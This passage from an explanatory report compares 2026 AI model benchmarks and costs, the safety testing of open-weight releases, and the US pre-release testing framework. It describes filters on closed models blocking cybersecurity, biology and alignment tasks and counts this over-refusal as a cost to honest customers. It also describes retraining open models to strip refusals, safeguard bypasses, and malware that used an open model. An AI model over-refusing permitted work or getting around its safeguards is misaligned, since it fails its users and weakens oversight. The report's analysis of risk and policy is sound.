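If checking is free, DeepSeek's model is still by far the cheapest. It becomes more expensive than Fable 5 once a check costs more than about $3.35, which is four minutes' work for someone paid $50 an hour. Cheap models are therefore best for work that a program can check, such as code with good automated tests, or for tasks so easy that the model hardly ever fails. K3 does well in both columns of this example, but only because of the assumed 80%.

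Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 on each of its long office projects, which also adds to the cost if an employee is waiting for the result.

### Why K3 scores both 57 and 44

Some sources give K3's index score as 57 and others as 44. Both are correct because Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times since July, and a revision can change every model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a September revision that changed how it samples and scales some results. K3's rating on one test of professional work went from 1,668 to 1,534, although the model itself had not changed.

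Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* gives K3's score on version 4.3.2 as 44, at $2.00 a task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* shows a similar change for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score fell from 44 to 31 while its cost per task rose from $0.04 to $0.12. The revised index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of command-line work. K3 scored only 13% on it, which helps explain why its total fell so far.

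K3 scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro in both the July and autumn tables. A score of 44 is especially easy to misuse because it is DeepSeek V4 Pro's in July and K3's in the autumn, so someone who took one number from each table would conclude that the two models were equally good.

K3 looked less impressive against American models on the revised scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at $3.26 a task, while K3 scored nine points lower and cost about 60% as much. At their lowest effort settings, Astra was cheaper, at $0.82 a task to K3's $1.15, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*.

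### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot recovered most of that ground on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model scored 55 on the same scale, fourth overall and two points above Astra. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which meant that an open-weight model now outscored, on this index, the flagship OpenAI had launched only two months earlier.

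Much of the improvement came from the kind of work tested by Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro's score rose from 13% to 67%. If all ten tests in the index counted equally, that gain would account for about 5 points of the index's 11-point rise. On a physics test, the score rose only from 23% to 25%.

Moonshot's own comparisons are also mixed. K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 to Opus 5.5's 46.3 on long programming tasks, but only 38.1 to 63.3 on scientific computing. CafeF cites a report that K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on 16 of Moonshot's 37 tests. K3.1 Pro did much worse on sudo L7, an outside benchmark of programming judgement from Surge AI, in which coding agents have to spot hidden risks and recognise when correct code is still the wrong thing to ship. It scored 16.7%, compared with 45.6% for Opus 5.5 and 50.6% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, and the benchmark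 has only 60 tasks, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

K3.1 Pro also shows that a lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. Moonshot cut its rates by a third, to $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. But 송 (2026), writing for the South Korean news site Wikitree, puts the cost per task at $2.11, slightly more than K3's $2.00. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, K3.1 Pro must have used nearly 60% more tokens per task than K3. Opus 5.5 still cost 2.8 times as much per task, or about $5.90, but K3.1 Pro was slower and gave longer answers. Moonshot sells a faster version at the same rates per token as Opus 5.5.

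K3.1 Pro's security scores matter more to the argument over restriction than its price does. It scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, up from K3's 41%, and 95% on one of the tests behind Artificial Analysis's security comparisons, up from 58%. UK AISI / CAISI used different tests, and these scores don't show whether K3.1 Pro could write the full exploits that K3 never managed. But the reassuring part of the July evaluation applies to K3 and may not hold for the stronger model, which people have been able to download since 4 November.

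### The gap in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. By late November, the top American model scored 65 on the index and the top Chinese model scored 47, eight points below K3.1 Pro's score in October. The Chinese score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, not because the models had become worse. Version 5.0.1 omits the professional-work test on which K3.1 Pro had come third, and includes the scientific-computing test on which Moonshot's own figures show K3.1 Pro far behind.

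EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December. That doesn't match the scores of 65 and 47, most likely because the figures come from different versions of the index. The 18-point gap is safer to use because it compares the two sides on the same date.

#### GDPx

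A newer benchmark avoids the problem of old scores but has its own weaknesses. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that models had up to eight hours for each task. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

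SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard put Opus 5.5 first, with 12.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, came tenth with 5.4%, and GLM-5.3 thirteenth with 2.7%. Tamindir and CafeF give the costs, from which it is possible to work out a rough cost per success:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
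| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | $0.94 | $17 |

The last column treats each score as a success rate, which is only approximately right because SemiAnalysis may give partial credit in some fields. DeepSeek's model costs about one fifty-fifth as much as Opus 5.5 per attempt and about one twenty-fifth as much per success, excluding the cost of checking the work. If checking an attempt costs more than about $40, Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper per success. That isn't much of an expert's time for a task that can take a model eight hours. More attempts also won't help with tasks that DeepSeek's model fails every time.

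The American scores would be higher without safeguards. Filters sometimes stopped Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra takes first place when SemiAnalysis leaves those fields out. Such restrictions hurt honest customers, who pay for a capable model and get a refusal. The scores may also be biased because the 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so a laboratory that buys from them might have an advantage.

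SemiAnalysis updated the results on 26 November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The best score had risen by more than half in under a month. OpenAI's models also performed best at almost every level of spending. The only other model to lead at any level was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the very lowest.

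## Safety testing of three open releases: gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and Hy4

When outsiders got around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every user at once. Moonshot can't do this for copies of Kimi K3 already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to look for dangers before publishing it, including those that appear only after someone alters the model. OpenAI, Moonshot and Tencent handled this very differently.

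| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Moonshot | Tencent |
| Weights published | 5 August 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Known testers of dangerous skills before that date | OpenAI and the non-profit SecureBio | UK AISI and CAISI | Tencent's own security laboratories |
| Tests on a version altered to be harmful | Yes | None reported | None reported |

### Safeguards on a service and in a file

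Of the main safeguards on a closed model, only the two built in during training remain in a downloaded copy:

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Possible | Gone |
| Filtering requests and answers | Possible, and the developer can improve the filters at any time | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds filters |
| Watching accounts and closing them | Possible | Gone |
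| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user finds a way around it | Present at first, but further training can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works if the model can't learn the skill another way | Still there, but further training can teach the missing skill |

The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to reviewing and patching code after tests showed it could develop exploits. OpenAI relies on its control of the service to enforce that limit, which someone who had the model's weights could ignore.

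People often alter open models to stop them refusing requests, and share the "uncensored" versions online. Not all of these people mean harm. The search company Perplexity, for example, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

Hosting companies can put filters around an open model. Few people own a server large enough for K3, so most of its users depend on the checks their host chooses. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated environment it runs in. This is good advice for an honest company, but an attacker can set up a system without these protections.

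### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI announced on 12 July 2025 that it would delay its open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. The company had planned to release the model the following week. It released the model, gpt-oss, 24 days after the announcement, about three weeks later than planned.

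Moonshot had released Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day before OpenAI announced the delay. According to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*, K2 fixed 65.8% of the bugs in a standard test of software repair, compared with 54.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. In late July, Alibaba released a new reasoning version of Qwen3, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5. The delay therefore gave Chinese laboratories more time to attract users before gpt-oss appeared, but K2 would have come out first anyway.

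Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker wouldn't use the model as released. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further, as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

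OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did not release the altered versions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the level of danger that it calls "High". In biology, a model is at this level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They found the following in biology:

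| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long written answers, some on harmful topics | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
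| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. After the extra training, it outscored the human experts. A developer that checked only for refusals would have thought the model very safe on this test. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it for that task.

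The altered model was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't alter the rival open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger, which erred on the side of caution. The larger weakness is that most of the biology tests measure written answers, and a person who gets a good answer might still fail in the laboratory.

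OpenAI must have done some of this work before it announced the delay. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out, so it didn't test K2. A developer starting from nothing might therefore need more than three weeks.

The study also produced a discouraging result about filtering training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. The researchers expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability trained without this reduction, but it did about as well. Removing all of the dangerous material might work better, but this result is a reason to test whether filtering has worked.

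By late 2026, gpt-oss was an old and fairly weak model, and the results don't apply to newer ones. When OpenAI released it, the company already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss passed because it was below that level. The same procedure could lead to the opposite decision about a stronger model.

### Kimi K3 and the change of approach in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's publicity for K3 covered the model's ranking, price and demonstrations. It is unclear what misuse tests the company ran before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment four days before Moonshot released the weights.

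K3's safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, and its limited skill was a bigger obstacle to attackers than those safeguards. The Decoder wrote that the model helped "without pushback". It did so without the kind of retraining OpenAI had needed to stop gpt-oss refusing.

AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and K3's results fitted that estimate. If the lag stays about the same, developers who release open models without effective safeguards will make each new level of hacking skill available to everyone within about half a year of closed models reaching it.

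Four days was hardly enough time to retrain K3 and check the result, so the government tests could have led to changes in the model only if Moonshot had been willing to miss its own deadline.

Moonshot was more careful with K3.1 Pro in October. It found that hacking material had unintentionally got into its training data and practice tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed this material but kept general programming. It then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the precautions. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

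Because the two versions are similar, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the filtering. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so Moonshot had only slowed the increase in hacking ability. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and an attacker could try to restore the lost skill with further training.

### Tencent's report on Hy4

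Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety testing. It published both 16 days later under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Tencent made three main claims about safety:

- It trained Hy4 only on defensive security material, such as how to identify and repair flaws. It left out material on building exploits, taking software apart to see how it works, and breaking into systems.
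- Specialists from its Xuanwu and Keen security laboratories found no obvious sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping with attacks.
- Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, clearly below the leading models. Tencent concluded that Hy4 would not make harmful experiments meaningfully easier.

The biology score comes from CafeF, which had seen no independent tests of Hy4 by 8 November. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* adds that Hy4 has extensive biology knowledge and is weaker mainly at designing open-ended experiments. This is somewhat reassuring because planning and correcting an experiment is harder than recalling facts. But OpenAI's study showed how much extra training can raise a biology score. Neither IT之家 nor Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*,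 mention testing an altered version of Hy4.

The line between defensive and offensive material is also hard to draw. Tencent counts generating proofs of concept as defensive. A proof of concept is a small demonstration that a flaw is real. A maintainer may need one before writing a patch, but an attacker can also build an exploit from it. OpenAI blocks requests to Astra for proof-of-concept exploits, so the two companies seem to disagree about whether this skill is defensive, though they may not mean exactly the same thing by the term.

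A bigger problem is that Tencent (2026) had already published the weights of Hy4 preview, an early version with the same 770 billion parameters, on 28 August, 12 weeks before the safety report on the final model. If the preview had a dangerous skill, Tencent could no longer withdraw the weights when the report appeared.

Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* says the company "would rather ship early and hear what breaks", referring to ordinary faults such as the model spending too long on complex tasks. Publishing early is a reasonable way to find such faults because users will move to a better version. But a person who wants a dangerous skill that only the older version has will keep using that version.

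### How much one release adds

OpenAI partly justified publishing gpt-oss by arguing that it would add little to the risk. On most of the biology tests, another downloadable model already scored at or near its level. This is the marginal-risk argument, in which the harm from a release is the difference it makes to what people could do already. If H is the expected harm from a set of available tools, then

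marginal harm = H(existing tools + new model) − H(existing tools)

If people can already download a model that is just as dangerous and just as easy to use, refusing to publish the new one would prevent almost no harm, and honest users would lose whatever it did better. The argument for publishing is then very strong.

The argument depends on what counts as an existing tool. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, so Moonshot could publish a model that wrote exploits as well as Astra without extending the frontier on that test. The public can't get those exploits from Astra, so such a release could add a great deal to what an attacker can do. Moonshot went further than this aim required when it filtered K3.1 Pro.

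A better baseline is what a particular attacker can get. That may include a closed model whose safeguards he can sometimes bypass, but he has to keep finding ways around them, and the developer may notice and close his account. OpenAI made a cautious comparison with open models and also used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model.

#### How small steps add up

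Each release also changes the baseline for the next. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 on a hacking test, and developers agree to publish only models that score at most 5 points higher than the best one available. Four developers then publish, in turn, models that score 45, 50, 55 and 60. Each follows the rule and can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they raised the best available score by 20 points.

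The marginal harms don't disappear when each is small. They add up exactly to the total:

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + (H₃ − H₂) + (H₄ − H₃) = H₄ − H₀

The steps may also differ in how much harm they do. If a model needs a score of about 58 to complete an attack without expert help, most of the harm may come from the last step, even though it raised the score no more than the earlier steps did.

In 2026, K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Six more increases of that size would take a downloadable model past the July scores of the leading American models. Real progress won't come in equal steps, but a rule based only on the latest increase could allow all six.

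A fixed limit can prevent this. OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss had reached the High threshold and whether it added much to what other open models could do. A model that reached High would have failed the first test even if a rival had just released a model almost as capable.

If one developer stops at the fixed limit and another doesn't, the dangerous model becomes available anyway, and the careful developer loses users for little benefit. This is a reason for several developers to share the same limits. The same problem also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate its rivals' capabilities, which is easier when nobody has tested their models independently.

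### Help for defenders and known misuse

Open models also help people protect themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to investigate the attack on its systems. Hanna Foerster, a computer science student at Cambridge, told Hall that companies offer some defensive researchers special access to closed models, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics can use an open model without asking permission.

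Moonshot argues that open models will help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A hospital could do this without sending private code to an outside company. But the benefit depends on someone fixing the flaws. Glasswing's long list of reported but unpatched flaws suggests that finding more won't help much where maintainers are already overloaded.

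Some misuse has been confirmed, though less than the warnings might suggest. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed government officials a malicious program that used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. The program collected information and copied documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military hacking group.

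This was a real attack using a Chinese open model, but the model probably contributed little, because a competent hacker could have written such commands by hand. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of carrying its own copy, so Hugging Face could in principle have cut off its access.

Another case was a false alarm. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on the smaller gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own prototype. The prototype showed that someone could build such a program with gpt-oss, but not that criminals were using one.

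AISI's warning about K3 and the fear that an open model will help someone make a biological weapon both concern risks rather than actual incidents. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was closed, so that attack isn't evidence of harm from open weights.

The small number of known cases is weak reassurance. A closed model's developer can search its records for suspicious requests and report what it finds, but when a criminal runs a model on his own computer, nobody else has those records. Investigators may recover the malicious code without learning which model wrote it, or whether a model was involved.

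### Which tests fit into a few weeks

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 seven days after its launch, which shows that outsiders can do useful tests quickly. OpenAI's study took longer and needed much more computing power. From these cases, it is possible to estimate roughly how long each kind of test takes:

| Test | Likely time | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of hacking or biology skills | Days | The least that the model can do |
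| Harmful requests to the released version | Days | Whether someone who hasn't altered the model will get help |
| Comparison with other open models | Days or weeks | How much the release adds at that date |
| Tests on a version trained to be harmful | Weeks, or longer without earlier preparation | Roughly how much a skilled attacker could get from the model with current methods |
| Comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions | Weeks or months, ideally during development | How much the filtering reduced a dangerous skill |
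| Laboratory trials with novices | Months | Whether good answers help people do the practical work |

A delay of three or four weeks therefore leaves time for the first three tests, and for the fourth if the developer has prepared. That may be long enough to find a reason not to publish the model, but it is too short to show that the model is safe in biology, because laboratory trials take longer.

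Wallace and colleagues note that a good score on their hacking tests wouldn't prove that a model had reached High, but a poor score would strongly suggest that it lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own. A poor score is strong evidence only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. It may mean very little if the model refused the tasks or had bad tools.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for smaller developers. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Spending $1 million on a test would have added about 18% to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. A government body could run the tests for several companies, but before each model's release it would need the weights or permission to train the model further.

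Test results also go out of date even though the weights stay the same. Foerster says much of the danger comes from the software that turns a model into an agent. In Semgrep's test, better software around GPT-5.5 tripled its score at finding flaws. An attacker who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can run it today with software that didn't exist when OpenAI tested the model.

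## The US testing framework of August 2026 and its exemption for open models

No federal law required OpenAI to test gpt-oss before publishing it. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration drew up a framework for testing powerful models before release, but the framework reportedly exempted open-weight models.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

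1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

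For the third step, the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. News reports usually shorten this to "30 days before release". If Anthropic had followed this process with Claude Mythos Preview, the government would have received the model before Project Glasswing's members did. Thirty days is the maximum, so a review could be much shorter.

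The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines a review, and under its terms nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns later, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The suspension of Fable 5, ten days after Trump signed the order, gave them good reason to worry. A developer that declines a review can still release its model, but it has less protection against any later action by officials.

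### The meeting on 4 August

The administration explained the process to companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta attended, according to TechCentral.ie. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported that evening.

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from people who described private discussions to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions.

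Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most. SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything, because their models were less advanced.

### Whose open models are exempt

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites sources who said that the policy wouldn't apply to open models at all. That would explain most of the apparent disagreement between two other early reports, which each described one part of the exemption. Ramkumar wrote that it covered open models made by US companies, while a Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said that the White House had exempted Chinese ones.

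All three reports rely on unnamed sources. The White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no immediate comment for Bloomberg, according to the longer version of its story on NDTV Profit. The June order, which is public, contains no exception for open models and defines a covered model only by its hacking ability. Officials therefore seem to have added the exemption when they wrote the framework, and they could probably remove it without a new order.

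Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting told companies the government might extend the framework to open models. Axios's sources also described a clause saying that the framework should not be read as restricting open models that are already public. The clause would still allow the government to test an open model before its release.

### Changes through early December

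The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have internal teams and outside auditors check that monitoring, and to have independent board committees review the results.

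Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord includes Nvidia, whose open models the August framework exempts. But Nvidia can monitor how a model is used only when it runs on Nvidia's own servers, so the accord offers little protection once someone downloads the weights.

Administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. None of these steps extended the August testing to open models, and neither did a new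 Commerce Department rule issued in November. That rule restricts remote access to American chips and servers, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains.

### The case for light regulation

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argues that AI changes too quickly for a regulatory regime. He told a security conference in Las Vegas that such a regime would "strangle" innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the official process. He wants companies and the government to share information under a flexible arrangement, and he says the administration is interested in supporting American open-source AI.

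He is right that detailed rules can go out of date quickly. A law that set a pass mark on a hacking test in January could be useless by June. The objection is weaker against a law that requires testing but lets experts update the tests. The June order already gives the NSA the job of maintaining its tests, and Congress could make submission compulsory while leaving that job to the agency.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a more positive case for openness in his first post on X, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (quoted in Noqta). He had also called Chinese open models "excellent" and predicted that China would win the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia makes open models, but it earns far more from selling chips. Every company that runs an open model on its own servers is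 a potential chip customer, whichever country the model comes from.

Huang was promoting *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter on Microsoft's website. It appeared on 24 July, four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter does not mention China. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent limits that officials might impose in the name of safety.

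The letter's main safety argument is that relying on too few suppliers is risky. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and if only a few companies supply the most capable models, a breach at one of them could affect everyone. The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Both arguments support keeping some strong open models available, but neither is a reason not to test them first. The letter also lists rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness.

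Many of them would make money from wider use of open models:

- Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models for paying customers.
- Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the servers, while Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips.
- Databricks and Coinbase use Chinese open models to cut their own costs.
- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that need cheap models.

Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only of models they had developed themselves, since Microsoft's cloud had offered Fable 5. OpenAI and Google signed later. Their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, although both also publish weaker open models and the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a strong one. Anthropic had not signed as of early August.

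### Anthropic's case for testing both

Amodei's call for mandatory tests includes open models because their developers can't withdraw a dangerous one after release. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, yet the August framework reportedly exempts open models.

In August, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, so the administration could still have defended the exemption by arguing that a government with few testers should start with the most dangerous models. That defence was weaker by October, when Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. The framework's definition wouldn't cover such a model however good it became, whereas a threshold based on skill would eventually cover it automatically.

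Anthropic sells only closed models, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counts it among the three companies that would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Testing also takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

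Anthropic's position also burdens Anthropic. In Massachusetts, it supported a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties for noncompliance. Axios reported in July that OpenAI had endorsed a version without those requirements. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have little reason to prefer the stricter bill, though a rich company might accept the expense if it hurt smaller ones more.

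### Whether the exemption sends users to untested models

Critics of the exemption say it helps Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings points to a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, says the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". If only closed American models go through review, they may reach customers later, and some customers may choose an open model instead.

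Chinese models were gaining users long before the framework existed. The Manhattan Institute cites figures showing that Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled over 45%. Trump didn't sign the testing order until June, so it can't have caused this growth. The framework might still add to it, but an analyst would have to separate its effect from those of low prices and better models.

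Exempt models can still be tested, as the British and American assessment of K3 showed. But that assessment couldn't delay K3's release, whereas an American developer that takes part in the framework gives officials time to raise concerns before anyone else has the model.

The effect on safety also depends on who switches. Criminals can download open models whether or not American companies use them, so they would gain nothing new if ordinary customers switched. Honest businesses could suffer if they built agents on models as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's. But the Manhattan Institute notes that OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 study, so the weakness doesn't come from publishing the weights.

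Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, replied that the framework was never "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Moonshot doesn't need the US government's goodwill and has no obvious reason to volunteer for a review, so including Chinese models would have changed little. This argument is reasonable for Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why the administration exempted American open models. Nvidia sent staff to the August meetings and could easily submit its open models for the same tests.

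### What a short review costs

Supporters of testing reply that a voluntary review of at most 30 days slows laboratories very little. Suppose a laboratory finishes new models on 1 January, 1 March and 1 May. With a full 30-day review, it would release them on 31 January, 31 March and 31 May. Each release is 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow as long as the laboratory keeps training during the reviews.

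If closed models are generally four to seven months ahead, as AISI estimates for hacking ability, a full month's delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the government and the developer tested the model at the same time, but officials want nearly finished models, which leaves less time for the tests to overlap.

Uncertainty about the rules may burden companies more than the tests do. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework, according to Ramkumar. Semafor pointed out before the August meeting that companies that officials hadn't briefed had to decide whether to take part in a process whose rules they couldn't see. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026).

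Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another advocate of light regulation, told Mitchell that the government may have good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret, but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Publishing the definitions, deadlines and grounds for raising an objection would reduce the cost to companies without giving away the tests.

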